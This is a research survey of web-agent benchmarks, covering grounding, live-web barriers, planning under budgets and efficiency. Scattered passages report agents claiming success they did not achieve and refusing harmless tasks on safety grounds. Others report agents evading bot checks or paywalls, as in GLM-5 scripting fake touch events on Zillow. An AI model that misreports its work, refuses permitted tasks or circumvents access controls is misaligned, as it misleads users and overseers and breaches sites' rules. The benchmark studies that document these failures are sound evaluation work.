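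That is an average of partial credit, so it isn't comparable with a WebArena success rate, where one wrong detail means a score of zero for the task. Still, the top models came close to full marks. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line accounted for all the points Opus lost and more than 80% of those the other top models lost.

Five models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to clicking, typing or saving. Misread values caused 48% to 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited. So on these tasks the best models have solved the narrow kind of grounding, even from screenshots, and the few points they still lose are mostly due to misreading the page.

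The agents rarely noticed their errors. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. Retrying doesn't reliably help, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong every time.

Running the same tasks without a browser works much like an oracle experiment. The agents received the files directly and edited them with code, so they didn't have to find anything in the Office interface. The top models scored two to three points higher this way, which is a rough estimate of how much the browser lowered their scores. Each attempt also cost much less, about 9 cents instead of 17 for Terra and 94 cents instead of $2.90 for Opus.

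Artificial Analysis considers other public browser benchmarks to be near saturation for frontier models too. Some results support this, such as GPT-5.4's 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, a test on live websites. Scores on WebArena Verified have also nearly stopped rising, but the best agent still fails a quarter of the tasks. WebArena-Pro is far from saturated. When Kerboua and colleagues gave each agent 50 steps on it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 64.3% on WebArena Verified, reached only 30.3% in a standard harness with added tools for video and audio.

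## Copied websites and the live web

Most of the scores so far come from websites that researchers host themselves. Agents that work for real users have to deal with sites that change, load slowly and try to block automated visitors. Copies leave out most of these difficulties, so scores on them may overstate agents' abilities and miss some kinds of failure entirely.

### What a copy leaves out

Zhou and colleagues hosted WebArena's sites themselves partly to avoid CAPTCHAs (puzzles that screen out automated visitors) and unpredictable changes.

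| On the live web | On a typical copy |
|---|---|
| Prices, listings and reviews change | The data is the same in every run |
| Cookie banners and pop-ups cover the page | Few or none |
| Users log in, sometimes with a code sent to their phone | The agent starts out logged in |
| CAPTCHAs and other bot checks | None |
| Pages load slowly or fail to load | Pages load reliably |
| Redesigns move the controls | The software version stays fixed |
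| Orders and messages reach real people | Researchers can undo every change |

Tasks on live websites go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, which was about two years old. In 47%, the task no longer worked or the recorded solution no longer matched the site. Miyai and colleagues used copied websites for WebChoreArena because many of its tasks involve collecting large amounts of information, and product listings and review counts on live sites change too often for the answers to be scored.

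An agent's results can vary between runs even on a copied website. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) introduces 10 websites whose behaviour is completely fixed, but notes that the model's output is still partly random and that its provider may change the service.

### Online-Mind2Web

By early 2025, some developers were reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager. Xue and colleagues doubted that agents were that good. They built an agent that only ran one Google search and opened a result, and it solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks.

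Xue and colleagues built a replacement, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. A person needs at most five steps for 83 tasks, six to ten for 143, and eleven or more for the other 74. The simple search agent solved only 22% of a 100-task sample. The team then tested six full agents. They started each one on the right website, told it not to use Google, and had at least two people judge every attempt.

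| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% |

SeeAct is the agent that Zheng and colleagues released in early 2024, and three of the newer agents did no better.

The drop from 90% comes from harder tasks, the ban on Google and better judging. WebVoyager's automatic judge agreed with people on fewer than 80% of attempts, and when it disagreed, it had often accepted an agent's false account of what the agent had done. Both benchmarks use live websites, so the drop doesn't measure the gap between copies and the live web.

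Of Operator's errors, 57.7% involved filters and sorting, and another 19.6% were navigation errors. Operator often ignored a number or date in the task or entered the wrong range. These are mostly failures to follow instructions, although some may be failures to recognise the right filter on the page.

Later scores are much higher but harder to compare. The best of 22 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was SeeAct with GPT-5, at 42.3%. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 92.8% for GPT-5.4, and Browser Use, a company that sells web agents, reported 97% for its product, scored by its own automatic judge. The company's comparison lists Operator at 61%, the same score it got from human evaluation in 2025, so the comparison probably mixes results from different judges.

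Steel.dev warns in *Online-Mind2Web* that scores on this benchmark can depend heavily on the judge. The OSU NLP Group, which runs the official leaderboard, asks teams to use o4-mini as the judge and to show it only the agent's actions, not its claims. The tasks may also have changed, since Xue and colleagues promised to replace any that stopped working. Agents have clearly improved a great deal since Operator, but a gap of a few points between two 2026 scores is weak evidence that one agent is better.

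### ClawBench

Most tasks in Online-Mind2Web involve finding things. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 144 live websites with 153 tasks that change something, such as ordering food, booking an appointment or applying for a job.

To test agents safely on live websites, a person first completes each task and identifies the web request that would make it final, such as the one that places an order. When an agent attempts the task, the software records and blocks that request but lets all others through. A model then compares the agent's run with the person's to judge whether the agent succeeded. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that have no single final request to block, and tasks that need a phone code or an identity document.

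| Model | Success rate | Median browser actions | Runs that hit the 30-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 5.2% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 7.2% |

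There were 68 tasks that none of the eight models solved. GPT-5.4's score is almost no evidence of its skill with websites, because in at least half of its runs the browser sent no web requests. The model ended 85 of its 153 runs itself, and Zhang and colleagues report that some agents refused harmless tasks on safety grounds. All eight models used the same harness, OpenClaw, and a different harness might have changed the ranking.

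Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and labelled the causes, sometimes giving a run more than one label.

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Bot check | 8 |
| Stopped before submitting | 7 |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| Wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Endless loop on a changing page | 3 |
| Made-up details in a form | 2 |

Failures caused by bot checks are due as much to the test as to the agent. If the sample is typical, they account for about 31 of Sonnet's 102 failures, and leaving those tasks out would raise its score from 33% to about 42%. That is still far below human performance, since a person completed every task when Zhang and colleagues built the benchmark.

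Some of the early stops may not be the agent's fault either. In one run, Sonnet put a cleanser and a serum in the cart on a cosmetics site, went to the checkout and began to fill in the address. The record ends mid-word in the street name, after less than three minutes. This looks more like a technical interruption than a failure to commit to the purchase, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe it.

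Sonnet made a clearer mistake in another run, where it had to order a Big Mac and 20 chicken nuggets from DoorDash with the fastest delivery. It reported that the cart was correct, but never chose the delivery option or submitted a valid order.

### Access barriers

In a ClawBench task, GLM-5 had to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow, where a "Press & Hold" check stopped it. It tried holding the button, then faked touch events with a script, and finally left for another rental site, where it submitted nothing. ClawBench counts this as a failure, and would have done the same if GLM-5 had stopped at once and told the user about the check.

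*AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives agents credit for honestly reporting that they were blocked. The benchmark covers nine types of barrier, including dead links, login walls, paywalls, CAPTCHAs and server failures that last for the whole attempt. It has 225 requests in a simulated web of 161 sites, each prepared in three versions. In the first, the page the user wants is open. In the second, a barrier blocks it, but a legitimate alternative exists, such as an archived copy. In the third, a barrier blocks it and the only other pages are misleading lookalikes, or there are none, so the agent succeeds only if it gives no answer and correctly reports what blocked it.

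Each independent source contains a different answer, so an agent's answer shows which page it relied on. An attempt also fails if the agent breaks an access rule, for example by solving a CAPTCHA or getting around a paywall.

| Model | Success without barriers | Success with barriers | Found a legitimate alternative | Handled dead ends correctly | Broke access rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.6% | 55.8% | 48.7% | 78.2% | 7.1% |
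| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 79.9% | 56.9% | 27.6% | 88.0% | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.9% | 57.8% | 52.0% | 68.4% | 11.0% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 99.1% | 27.1% | 42.7% | 19.1% | 28.7% |
| Average of 13 models | 89.4% | 43.7% | 35.2% | 58.0% | 11.0% |

MiniMax did best of the 13 models when nothing blocked it and second worst when something did, so an agent's score on pages that work normally can be a poor guide to how it handles blocked ones. Claude Haiku and DeepSeek had similar totals for different reasons. Haiku rarely found another source but usually reported that it was stuck, while DeepSeek found more sources but averaged over 37 steps on requests that had no solution.

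These failures involve both grounding and planning. Agents need grounding, in the broad sense, to tell the requested article from a lookalike, and they need planning to switch from a blocked route to an archive. Some failures may have another cause, because Liu and colleagues didn't tell the agents the access rules. When they added the rules and a checklist to DeepSeek's prompt, its success rate with barriers rose from 57.8% to 70.7%.

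The simulated web is also harsher than the real one because its search engine ranks the lookalikes first. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded 180 real barriers on 121 sites and replayed them to the agents. The agents' average success rate was 63.4%, and they found a legitimate alternative in 70.1% of the cases where one existed. They also broke access rules more often, in 17.7% of attempts.

### Do copies understate the grounding problem?

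Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct evidence in *StressWeb*. They built 10 websites with 149 tasks and ran every task, with the same instruction, on a clean version and six disturbed versions. Programs checked how many of each task's intermediate and final goals the agent reached. The table gives the average for eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Version of the site | What changed | Checkpoints passed |
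|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54% |
| Code noise | Decoy elements, split-up text | 50% |
| Layout changes | Text resized, elements moved or rotated | 46% |
| Failed actions | Clicks and typing sometimes did nothing | 46% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupted the task | 43% |
| New click rule, with a notice | Some items needed a double click | 31% |
| New click rule, without a notice | The same, with no explanation | 26% |

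Messy code and layouts lowered the agents' scores by four and eight points, so clean copies probably do hide some grounding errors. The largest drop, 28 points, came when a single click only selected an item and the agent had to work out from the page that it needed to click twice. This counts as grounding only if the term includes noticing what an action did. Few real websites have such a rule, so this drop isn't an estimate of what agents lose on the live web.

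People passed every checkpoint on every version and needed only seven steps on the clean one, which had no disturbances. On that version, the models averaged between 49 and 80 steps and still missed almost half of the checkpoints. They also judged their own work badly, and under the unannounced click rule some claimed several times as many successes as they had.

*WAREX* (2025) applies a similar idea to existing benchmarks. It puts a program between the agent and the website that adds network errors, slow scripts and pop-ups to WebArena and two other tests, so researchers don't have to build new sites.

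ClawBench includes at least one clear case of a live web page that was hard to ground. GPT-5.4 had to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle, whose calendar didn't offer its time slots as ordinary controls. It tried about a dozen scripts and gave up. Qwen 3.5 switched to the month view, typed in the times and succeeded, so choosing a better approach avoided the grounding problem.

Other evidence suggests that real pages are not much harder for agents to read than copied ones. The best agents score over 90% on Online-Mind2Web, well above the best WebArena scores, even though Online-Mind2Web covers far more websites. Most of Sonnet's sampled failures on ClawBench involved access or stopping early, and only four involved picking the wrong product.

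None of these studies ran the same tasks on a website and on a faithful copy of it, which would be the fairest test. The 2022 WebShop experiment on Amazon comes closest, but its agents saw only plain text, without the clutter that makes grounding difficult. Copies probably understate grounding errors, but they seem to understate problems with access, unexpected responses and final submissions even more.

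### Replicas of popular sites

In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues tried to combine realism with repeatability by building replicas of 11 well-known websites, including Amazon, Airbnb, Gmail and Uber. The replicas have fixed data and dates, and the agent starts out logged in with no CAPTCHAs. Researchers can also switch on problems, such as slow responses or a failure to find a driver, or remove the labels that feed the accessibility tree. This lets them test rare situations they couldn't cause on the real Uber.

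The benchmark has 112 tasks. A program checks tasks that change something by comparing the site's stored data before and after, and a model grades the answers to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best with the standard harness, at 41.07%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 38.39%. People who had never seen the replicas scored 96.42% with a limit of three minutes per task.

Agents often failed to check their work. One agent had to buy two items, clicked the wrong button for the second, and paid for a cart with only one. On the Uber replica, agents ended up in the menu for scheduling a later ride and couldn't get back out.

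Replicas aren't always easier for an agent than the live web. OpenAI's computer-use model scored only 7.14% on REAL, which uses copied websites, although Operator, the agent it powered, led the 2025 results on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live ones. The gap is too large to come from the websites alone, and the way Garg and colleagues connected the model to the test may explain much of it.

AGI, Inc., the company behind REAL, later reported that its own agent completed 99.8% of 1,000 shopping tasks on a replica. Results from one replica can't show how well an agent shops on other sites, particularly if the agent's developers know the replica well.

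### Variety in WebArena-Pro

Kerboua and colleagues made WebArena-Pro more realistic by adding variety. Its 20 applications include two file-storage services with different folder systems and permission rules, so an agent can't rely on knowing just one. But the benchmark's software handles the logins, and self-hosted sites don't need to screen out bots, so WebArena-Pro doesn't test most of the barriers in ClawBench or AgentHeal.

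The tasks are harder than a random sample of office work would be, because the researchers had a model attempt each proposed task and discarded those it solved on the first try. The 96 tasks that span several applications are harder still. Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol completed 67.2% of the single-site tasks and 52.1% of the multi-application tasks, while Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 completed 65.7% and 55.2%. The open model Gemma 4 31B, in a simpler harness, completed 38.2% and 13.5%.

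When Kerboua and colleagues presented the benchmark at the ICML conference in 2026, the best score was 37.0%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. By November it was 62.3%. Newer models and harnesses designed for coding agents each account for some of the rise. In the November tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 48.0% in one of these harnesses, OpenCode, and 30.3% in the standard harness, although its audio and video tools also differed between the two. The 30.3% is lower than the model's ICML score, so the test setup had probably changed too.

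## Do these benchmarks test planning under limited resources?

Most of the failures so far involved misreading a page, not noticing what a click did, or stopping too early. Few involved using a limited resource badly, and some researchers think this is because web benchmarks rarely limit resources.

*DeepPlanning*, a paper by researchers at Alibaba, states this view most directly in its discussion of WebShop, Mind2Web, WebArena, WebVoyager and two newer web benchmarks. It argues that weak grounding limits agents' performance on these tests, and that the tests mostly reward following complex instructions. It also argues that they don't properly examine whether a model can check a plan and backtrack when a shared limit, such as a total budget, rules the plan out. Both disputed claims appear in this short passage, which is part of a review of earlier work. The researchers ran no experiment on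 web benchmarks to support either claim.

### The argument step by step

No single paper sets out the whole argument, but several make parts of it.

Each task begins with text that states the goal and the conditions, which is what the Alibaba researchers mean by instruction following. A WebShop instruction gives the colour, the attributes and the price limit, and the question about MIT and Logan airport gives the order of the trip and both modes of travel. The agent has to find out how the site works but rarely has to choose its own goal.

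A wrong click also matters little, because the agent can usually undo it. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* that an agent exploring several routes on a simulated site can return to an earlier page because its software resets the site and repeats the actions that led there. They add that many actions on the real web can't be undone, such as submitting an order on Amazon. Wrong clicks therefore matter little in most of WebArena, where an agent can leave a page or abandon a form, but they matter much more in real shopping.

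Steps are the only resource that can run out in these benchmarks. The Alibaba researchers describe WebShop's overall constraints as "ineffective", and its price limit applies to a single purchase. Even steps are seldom scarce, since GPT-5.5 solved about as many WebArena-Lite tasks with a limit of 15 steps as with 25.

Finally, every acceptable result gets the same score, however the agent reached it. *Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two agents that audit an expense claim. One looks at the relevant entries and decides. The other keeps reopening files and running failed queries before it reaches the same decision, and both get the same score. Shahnovsky and Dror similarly criticize pass-or-fail scoring in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, because it gives no credit for an efficient route or for recovering from a mistake.

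### Two items for $75

Suppose a shopper needs a kettle and a toaster and can spend at most $75. The cheapest kettle costs $40 in one shop, and the cheapest toaster costs $38 in another. A third shop sells each for $45 and takes $20 off orders of $80 or more.

| Kettle | Toaster | Total | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $38 | $78 | No |
| $45 (third shop) | $38 | $83 | No |
| $40 | $45 (third shop) | $85 | No |
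| $45 (third shop) | $45 (third shop) | $90 − $20 = $70 | Yes |

An agent that picks each item well spends $78 and fails. It can't fix the basket one item at a time, because switching only the kettle or only the toaster to the third shop raises the total. It has to compare whole baskets, and it has to learn about the discount before it dismisses the $45 offers. The number of possible baskets also grows quickly, reaching $5^6 = 15{,}625$ for six items with five offers each.

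A WebShop agent buys one product, so in the sneaker task it can check the colour, the soles and the $90 limit on the pages for a single shoe. Careful searching and reading are enough to complete the task. Both instructions state a price limit, but only the WebShop agent can check it one product at a time.

The basket is still a small problem, because a capable model given all the prices and the discount rule would only need to add up four totals. The planning consists of knowing which information to collect before choosing, and not settling on the first good offer.

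### Do agents that plan more score higher?

If web tasks required a lot of planning, agents that plan more should do much better than agents that plan less. Shahnovsky and Dror sort web agents into three classes by how they plan. A step-by-step agent, such as the original WebArena agent, chooses one action for the current page, carries it out, and starts again from the next page. A tree-search agent records the pages it has reached, scores them, and continues from the most promising one, even if it has to go back. A full-plan agent writes out all its steps before it acts.

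They compare these classes to classical search algorithms and liken the step-by-step agent to breadth-first search. The comparison is loose, because breadth-first search tries every option at one depth before going deeper, whereas a step-by-step agent tries only one option at each step.

Shahnovsky and Dror ran a step-by-step agent and a full-plan agent on all 812 WebArena tasks, both with GPT-4o-mini and up to 30 steps. The step-by-step agent succeeded on 38.4% and the full-plan agent on 36.3%, a difference of about 17 tasks. The step-by-step agent carried out 82% of the steps that a person had taken, against 58% for the full-plan agent. The full-plan agent more often did what it had just said it would do (89%, against 82% for the step-by-step agent). These results suggest that a plan written in advance adds little on WebArena, but the overall success rates are doubtful because the rates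 given for the individual sites are all 13% or lower, which can't average to 38%.

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, looked for the tasks where a plan should help most. They ran an agent without a separate planner on 381 WebArena tasks, five times with each of five models, and kept the 158 tasks that it failed all 25 times. For each of these, a planner model wrote a plan from the instruction and a screenshot of the first page, and an executor model had at most 30 actions to follow it. The plans came in four formats: a list of sub-goals, a checklist, pseudocode and a short narrative. The researchers also tried an agent that rewrote its own plan at every step.

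The planning agents solved 45 of the 158 tasks at least once. Zambrano and colleagues conclude that planning made unachievable tasks achievable, but the agents had many chances. There were 39 combinations of models and plan formats, and each ran five times, which makes about 195 attempts per task. The best single combination solved 10.7% of the tasks, or 17, at least once in its five runs. On those 17 tasks it succeeded in 47% of its runs, so its success rate over all attempts was only

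$$0.107 \cdot 0.47 \approx 5\%$$

Extra attempts alone probably explain part of the gain. After one run with each of the five models, 188 tasks were unsolved. Four more runs with each model, without a planner, solved 30 of them. Zambrano and colleagues acknowledge that more runs could have shrunk the set of hard tasks. They didn't run a fair control, which would have given the agent without a planner another 195 attempts at each task. Many of the remaining 158 tasks may also be faulty, as were more than half of the tasks that all three of Miyai and colleagues' models failed.

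A sensible plan isn't enough if the agent loses track of what it has done, as happened in two of the published failures. One task was to reduce a product's price by 10%. The agent that rewrote its plan at each step worked out the right price, but instead of saving the change it reduced the price again, and it kept reducing it until step 30. On a map task, the agent's updated plan listed the click on "Go" as done when the agent hadn't clicked it, so the agent spent its remaining steps waiting for a route.

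### Looking ahead and searching

Gu and colleagues built WebDreamer, an agent that predicts the result of each action before it takes one. At every step, a language model proposes several actions, drops the irrelevant ones, and writes a short prediction of how the page would change after each of the rest. Separate model calls rate each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the agent takes the action with the highest average rating. In one example, the agent is looking for a computer disk and compares clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into a search box. Clicking "Electronics" gets the highest score, 0.8.

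The success rates below are for agents that used GPT-4o.

| Agent | VisualWebArena (233 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Tree search on the site itself | 26.2% | – | – |

Predicting the results of actions clearly helped, since the gain was small when Gu and colleagues had the model rate actions without doing so. Tree search did slightly better than WebDreamer on VisualWebArena, but it took about three times as many steps as the agent without look-ahead and about ten times as long. On the classified ads site, a task took 749 seconds with tree search, 184 with WebDreamer and 68 with no look-ahead. Gu and colleagues couldn't run tree search on live websites because they had no way to reset the sites.

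WebDreamer worked best when it looked only one step ahead. With two or three steps its success rate fell, although it stayed above that of the agent without look-ahead. Gu and colleagues found that in longer simulations the model imagined convenient actions that the predicted page wouldn't have offered, so every route began to look promising. The drop is therefore better evidence of how badly GPT-4o predicted websites than of how much planning the tasks need.

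Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLAN-MCTS*, searched over larger units. Their agent chooses between subplans, such as "Filter results by price", and a separate component works out the clicks. The method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which divides a limited number of trials between options that have done well and options it has hardly tried. At page $s$, it picks the subplan $p$ with the highest value of

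$$Q(s,p) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,p)}}$$

Here $Q(s,p)$ is the average reward the subplan has earned, $N(s,p)$ is how often the agent has tried it, $N(s)$ is the number of trials from that page, and $c$ sets how much the agent favours subplans it has tried less often. Suppose $c = 1$ and the agent has tried one subplan four times, with an average reward of 0.5, and another once, with a reward of 0.4. The first has a value of about 1.13 and the second about 1.67, so the agent tries the second again.

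After each subplan, a model checks whether the agent carried it out and separately rates how far the task has advanced. The reward is the product of the two, so it is zero if the agent failed to carry out the subplan. In that case, the agent rewrites the subplan and tries again.

On the full WebArena benchmark, searching over subplans beat searching over single actions with both models that the researchers tested.

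| Method | Qwen3-VL-32B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Simple search over actions | 29.3% | 45.5% |
| Monte Carlo search over actions | 29.3% | 45.8% |
| Simple search over subplans | 34.8% | 50.0% |
| Monte Carlo search over subplans | 38.8% | 55.3% |

This is the best evidence here that weighing alternatives matters on WebArena, since the two Monte Carlo methods differ mainly in what they compare. But all four methods search, so the table doesn't show how much an agent gains by searching. PLAN-MCTS scored 39.2% with GPT-4o, while AgentOccam reached 42.9% with the same model and no tree search in *WebNavigator*'s comparison of harnesses. Part of the gap may come from the map tasks, for which Zhang and colleagues used the live OpenStreetMap site.

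### Long tasks and tasks on several sites

Defenders of these benchmarks can reply that planning just means finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Gu and colleagues define it roughly this way, and by that definition almost every web task requires planning. The reply is strongest for long tasks and for tasks that span several sites, such as WebArena's museum route task.

WebChoreArena tests agents on long tasks. Miyai and colleagues wrote its 532 tasks for WebArena's shop, shop administration, forum and GitLab sites, and 65 of them use more than one site. Most of the 532 tasks test memory or arithmetic. In one, the agent collects review scores from a product category, in another it adds up the comments on the top 40 posts in a forum, and in a third it looks up pricing rules on one page and applies them to an order on another. GPT-4o scored 42.8% on WebArena but at most 6.8% on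 these tasks, and GPT-5 scored below 50% on them.

The tasks are much harder than WebArena's, but the need to make choices is not the main reason. Miyai and colleagues define a chore as a series of routine operations with a clearly specified goal. An agent that adds up 40 comment counts needs patience, accurate reading and a reliable memory. The pricing-rule task comes closer to planning, since the agent has to realise that it needs the rules before it can complete the order. But that task has only one correct result, and the agent has no scarce resource to divide.

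STRUCTUREDAGENT (Lobo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, supports the reply better. The agent keeps its plan as a tree, in which some nodes are sub-goals that all have to succeed and others are alternatives of which one is enough. To find a highly rated recipe for vegan brownies, for example, it has to search, choose a recipe and then note it down. The choice can branch into recipe A or recipe B. If a step fails, the agent can repair that part of the plan or move to an alternative.

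Lobo and colleagues compared it with AgentOccam, whose planning actions are simpler. The Amazon scores in the table are averages across the three language models that judged the attempts.

| Tasks | STRUCTUREDAGENT | AgentOccam |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena, 630 tasks | 53% | 46% |
| Amazon shopping, 100 tasks | 54.7% | 44.7% |
| WebArena Verified Hard, 255 tasks | 35.7% | 27.8% |
| Its 48 tasks across several sites | 0% | 0% |

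On 89 shorter tasks from WebVoyager, both agents scored between 78% and 80%. Of the 100 Amazon tasks, 60 combine several conditions, and on these the new agent took many more steps because it tried more strategies before giving up. A better planner seems to help on tasks with many conditions to track, but hardly at all on short ones. The benefit also depends on the model, since the overall advantage disappeared when Lobo and colleagues replaced Claude with Kimi-K2 on a subset of WebArena.

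To find the source of the gain, Lobo and colleagues switched off the repairs and the alternatives, separately and together, using Claude Haiku 4.5. On the 60 harder Amazon tasks, the full agent got 37% of its failed steps working again. Without repairs, it recovered none. With alternatives but no repairs, it completed 13.3% of the tasks, compared with 16.7% with neither, a difference of two tasks. The trees contained an average of 0.6 or fewer alternatives per task. Most of the recovery therefore came from noticing that a step had failed and fixing it, while choosing well between routes beforehand contributed little.

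Neither agent solved any of the 48 multi-site tasks, which look like the benchmark's best test of planning. In the original WebArena, site maps helped agents most on multi-site tasks, so much of the difficulty may come from finding the right pages.

### Money, time and seats

DeepPlanning tests the kind of planning that the basket example requires. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks in English. The agent calls functions that search a database for flights, hotels, products or coupons instead of using web pages, so it doesn't have to find buttons or read a cluttered layout. A travel task comes with an average of 7,708 database records and a shopping task with 171.

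In a travel task, the agent must schedule every part of a two- to seven-day trip and give the cost of each item. A longer museum visit can make the traveller miss a train, and a better hotel can push the trip over its budget. The agent will find some limits only if it looks for them, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day or a flight with two seats left for a party of four.

The shopping tasks start with products chosen to fit a theme, and the researchers then add conditions. In the simplest tasks, the agent matches products to a description. Harder ones add price ranges across the cart, and the hardest add coupon rules, so a more expensive item can lower the final total. The researchers adjust the database until exactly one cart is best. An answer counts as fully correct only if the agent finds that cart, so an acceptable but worse purchase fails. In WebShop, by contrast,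 any product that meets the conditions can earn full marks.

The scores below are the percentages of tasks with a fully correct answer, averaged over four runs. Each model could make up to 400 function calls per task.

| Model | Travel | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 35.0% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 0.4% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 22.7% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, without reasoning | 6.7% | 45.8% |
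| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 0.7% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | 0.0% | 10.6% |

These models date from late 2025. The average score across both domains rose from 31.6% for GPT-5 to 44.6% for GPT-5.2, so the strongest models of late 2026 very likely score higher.

The low travel scores don't all come from poor planning. A plan has to pass eight groups of common-sense checks, on matters such as opening hours and correct sums, and also meet every personal request. GPT-5.2 passed 88.5% of the groups on average and met all the personal requests in 83.3% of tasks. If its errors were independent, it would produce a perfect plan in

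$$0.885^8 \cdot 0.833 \approx 31\%$$

of tasks, close to the 35.0% that it achieved. The Alibaba researchers read the gap between high partial scores and low final scores as a failure to join correct pieces into a coherent plan. Much of the gap would appear in any long list of conditions, including a list that tested only instruction following. But some of the checks do concern the whole plan, such as whether the times overlap.

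Their review of errors gives more direct evidence. They labelled 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning, often finding several errors in one attempt. The most common errors were problems with the plan as a whole, such as overlapping times or missed combinations of products and coupons. They found 101 of these in the 80 travel failures and 52 in the 60 shopping failures. Some failures had simpler causes, such as never looking up the travel time between two places or copying a price of 100 yuan as 150.

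A low score doesn't show that a benchmark tests planning. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 73.2% of WebArena's tasks in a specialised harness and only 0.7% of DeepPlanning's travel tasks, which fits the claim that the two benchmarks test different abilities. But it scored 18.0% on WebShop with only a prompt and 15 steps, compared with 42.5% on DeepPlanning's shopping tasks with reasoning. WebShop has no basket to optimise, but the model probably found it harder because of its noisy product text and exact matching. The settings differ too much for a precise comparison.

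### The agent's own time and tokens

The task includes a money budget, but an agent also uses computing time and tokens. Some researchers treat web benchmarks as tests of decisions when computing time and tokens are limited. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (Park, Im and Kwon, 2026) uses WebShop alongside ALFWorld, a household simulation, and a set of instruction-following games.

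Their agent can request advice from a second model call, the critic, before it acts. Advice uses tokens, so the agent should request it only if the expected improvement justifies them. The agent can't calculate that improvement, so it relies on its own uncertainty instead. It requests advice when its probabilities are spread over many actions or its two most probable actions are almost tied. On ALFWorld, this method raised the success rate from 24.6% to 78.3% while using about as many tokens as a standard agent. Part of the improvement came from training the agent on its successful attempts.

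This is a decision about a limited resource, but the researchers built it into the agent. WebShop doesn't penalize asking for advice, so an agent that asked for it at every step would get the same reward for the same purchase.

TAE-Bench, which Liu and colleagues introduced in November 2026, measures that spending directly. Its 191 tasks involve documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code, and all models use the same harness and 27 tools. In 148 routine tasks, the agent follows given rules, for example by applying a reimbursement policy to receipts. In the other 43, which the researchers call strategic, the agent has to infer something unstated or compare explanations, for example by working out which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet.

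For each task, people identified the facts and intermediate results an agent could legitimately need. A program then counts a call as effective if it produces one of these for the first time or prepares for a call that does. Repeated, failed and irrelevant calls don't count. The effective share in the table is an average over successful attempts, while calls and tokens are averages over all attempts.

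| Model | Routine tasks solved | Strategic tasks solved | Calls per strategic task | Tokens per strategic task | Effective share on strategic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.2% | 65.1% | 26.2 | 0.93 million | 52.4% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 90.5% | 65.1% | 62.4 | 4.85 million | 33.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 93.2% | 60.5% | 24.8 | 0.79 million | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.8% | 60.5% | 34.2 | 2.46 million | 46.2% |
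| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.2% | 51.2% | 23.9 | 0.81 million | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.1% | 41.9% | 92.7 | 12.58 million | 22.3% |

In one routine task, four models correctly audited 32 receipts. Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and finished with 14 tool calls. Terra read all 32 separately and used 50 calls, but it sent many of them together and so needed only nine rounds of feedback. DeepSeek used 85 calls in 58 rounds. Sol's plan used fewer calls and Terra's used fewer rounds, so which is better depends on whether calls or waiting time matter more.

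The effective share can understate an agent's efficiency. An agent can make useful checks that the list of facts doesn't cover, and one that explores a hard problem thoroughly will look wasteful. Efficiency also doesn't affect whether an attempt passes. Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro get the same accuracy score because they solved the same number of strategic tasks, even though Kimi used more than twice as many calls and about five times as many tokens.
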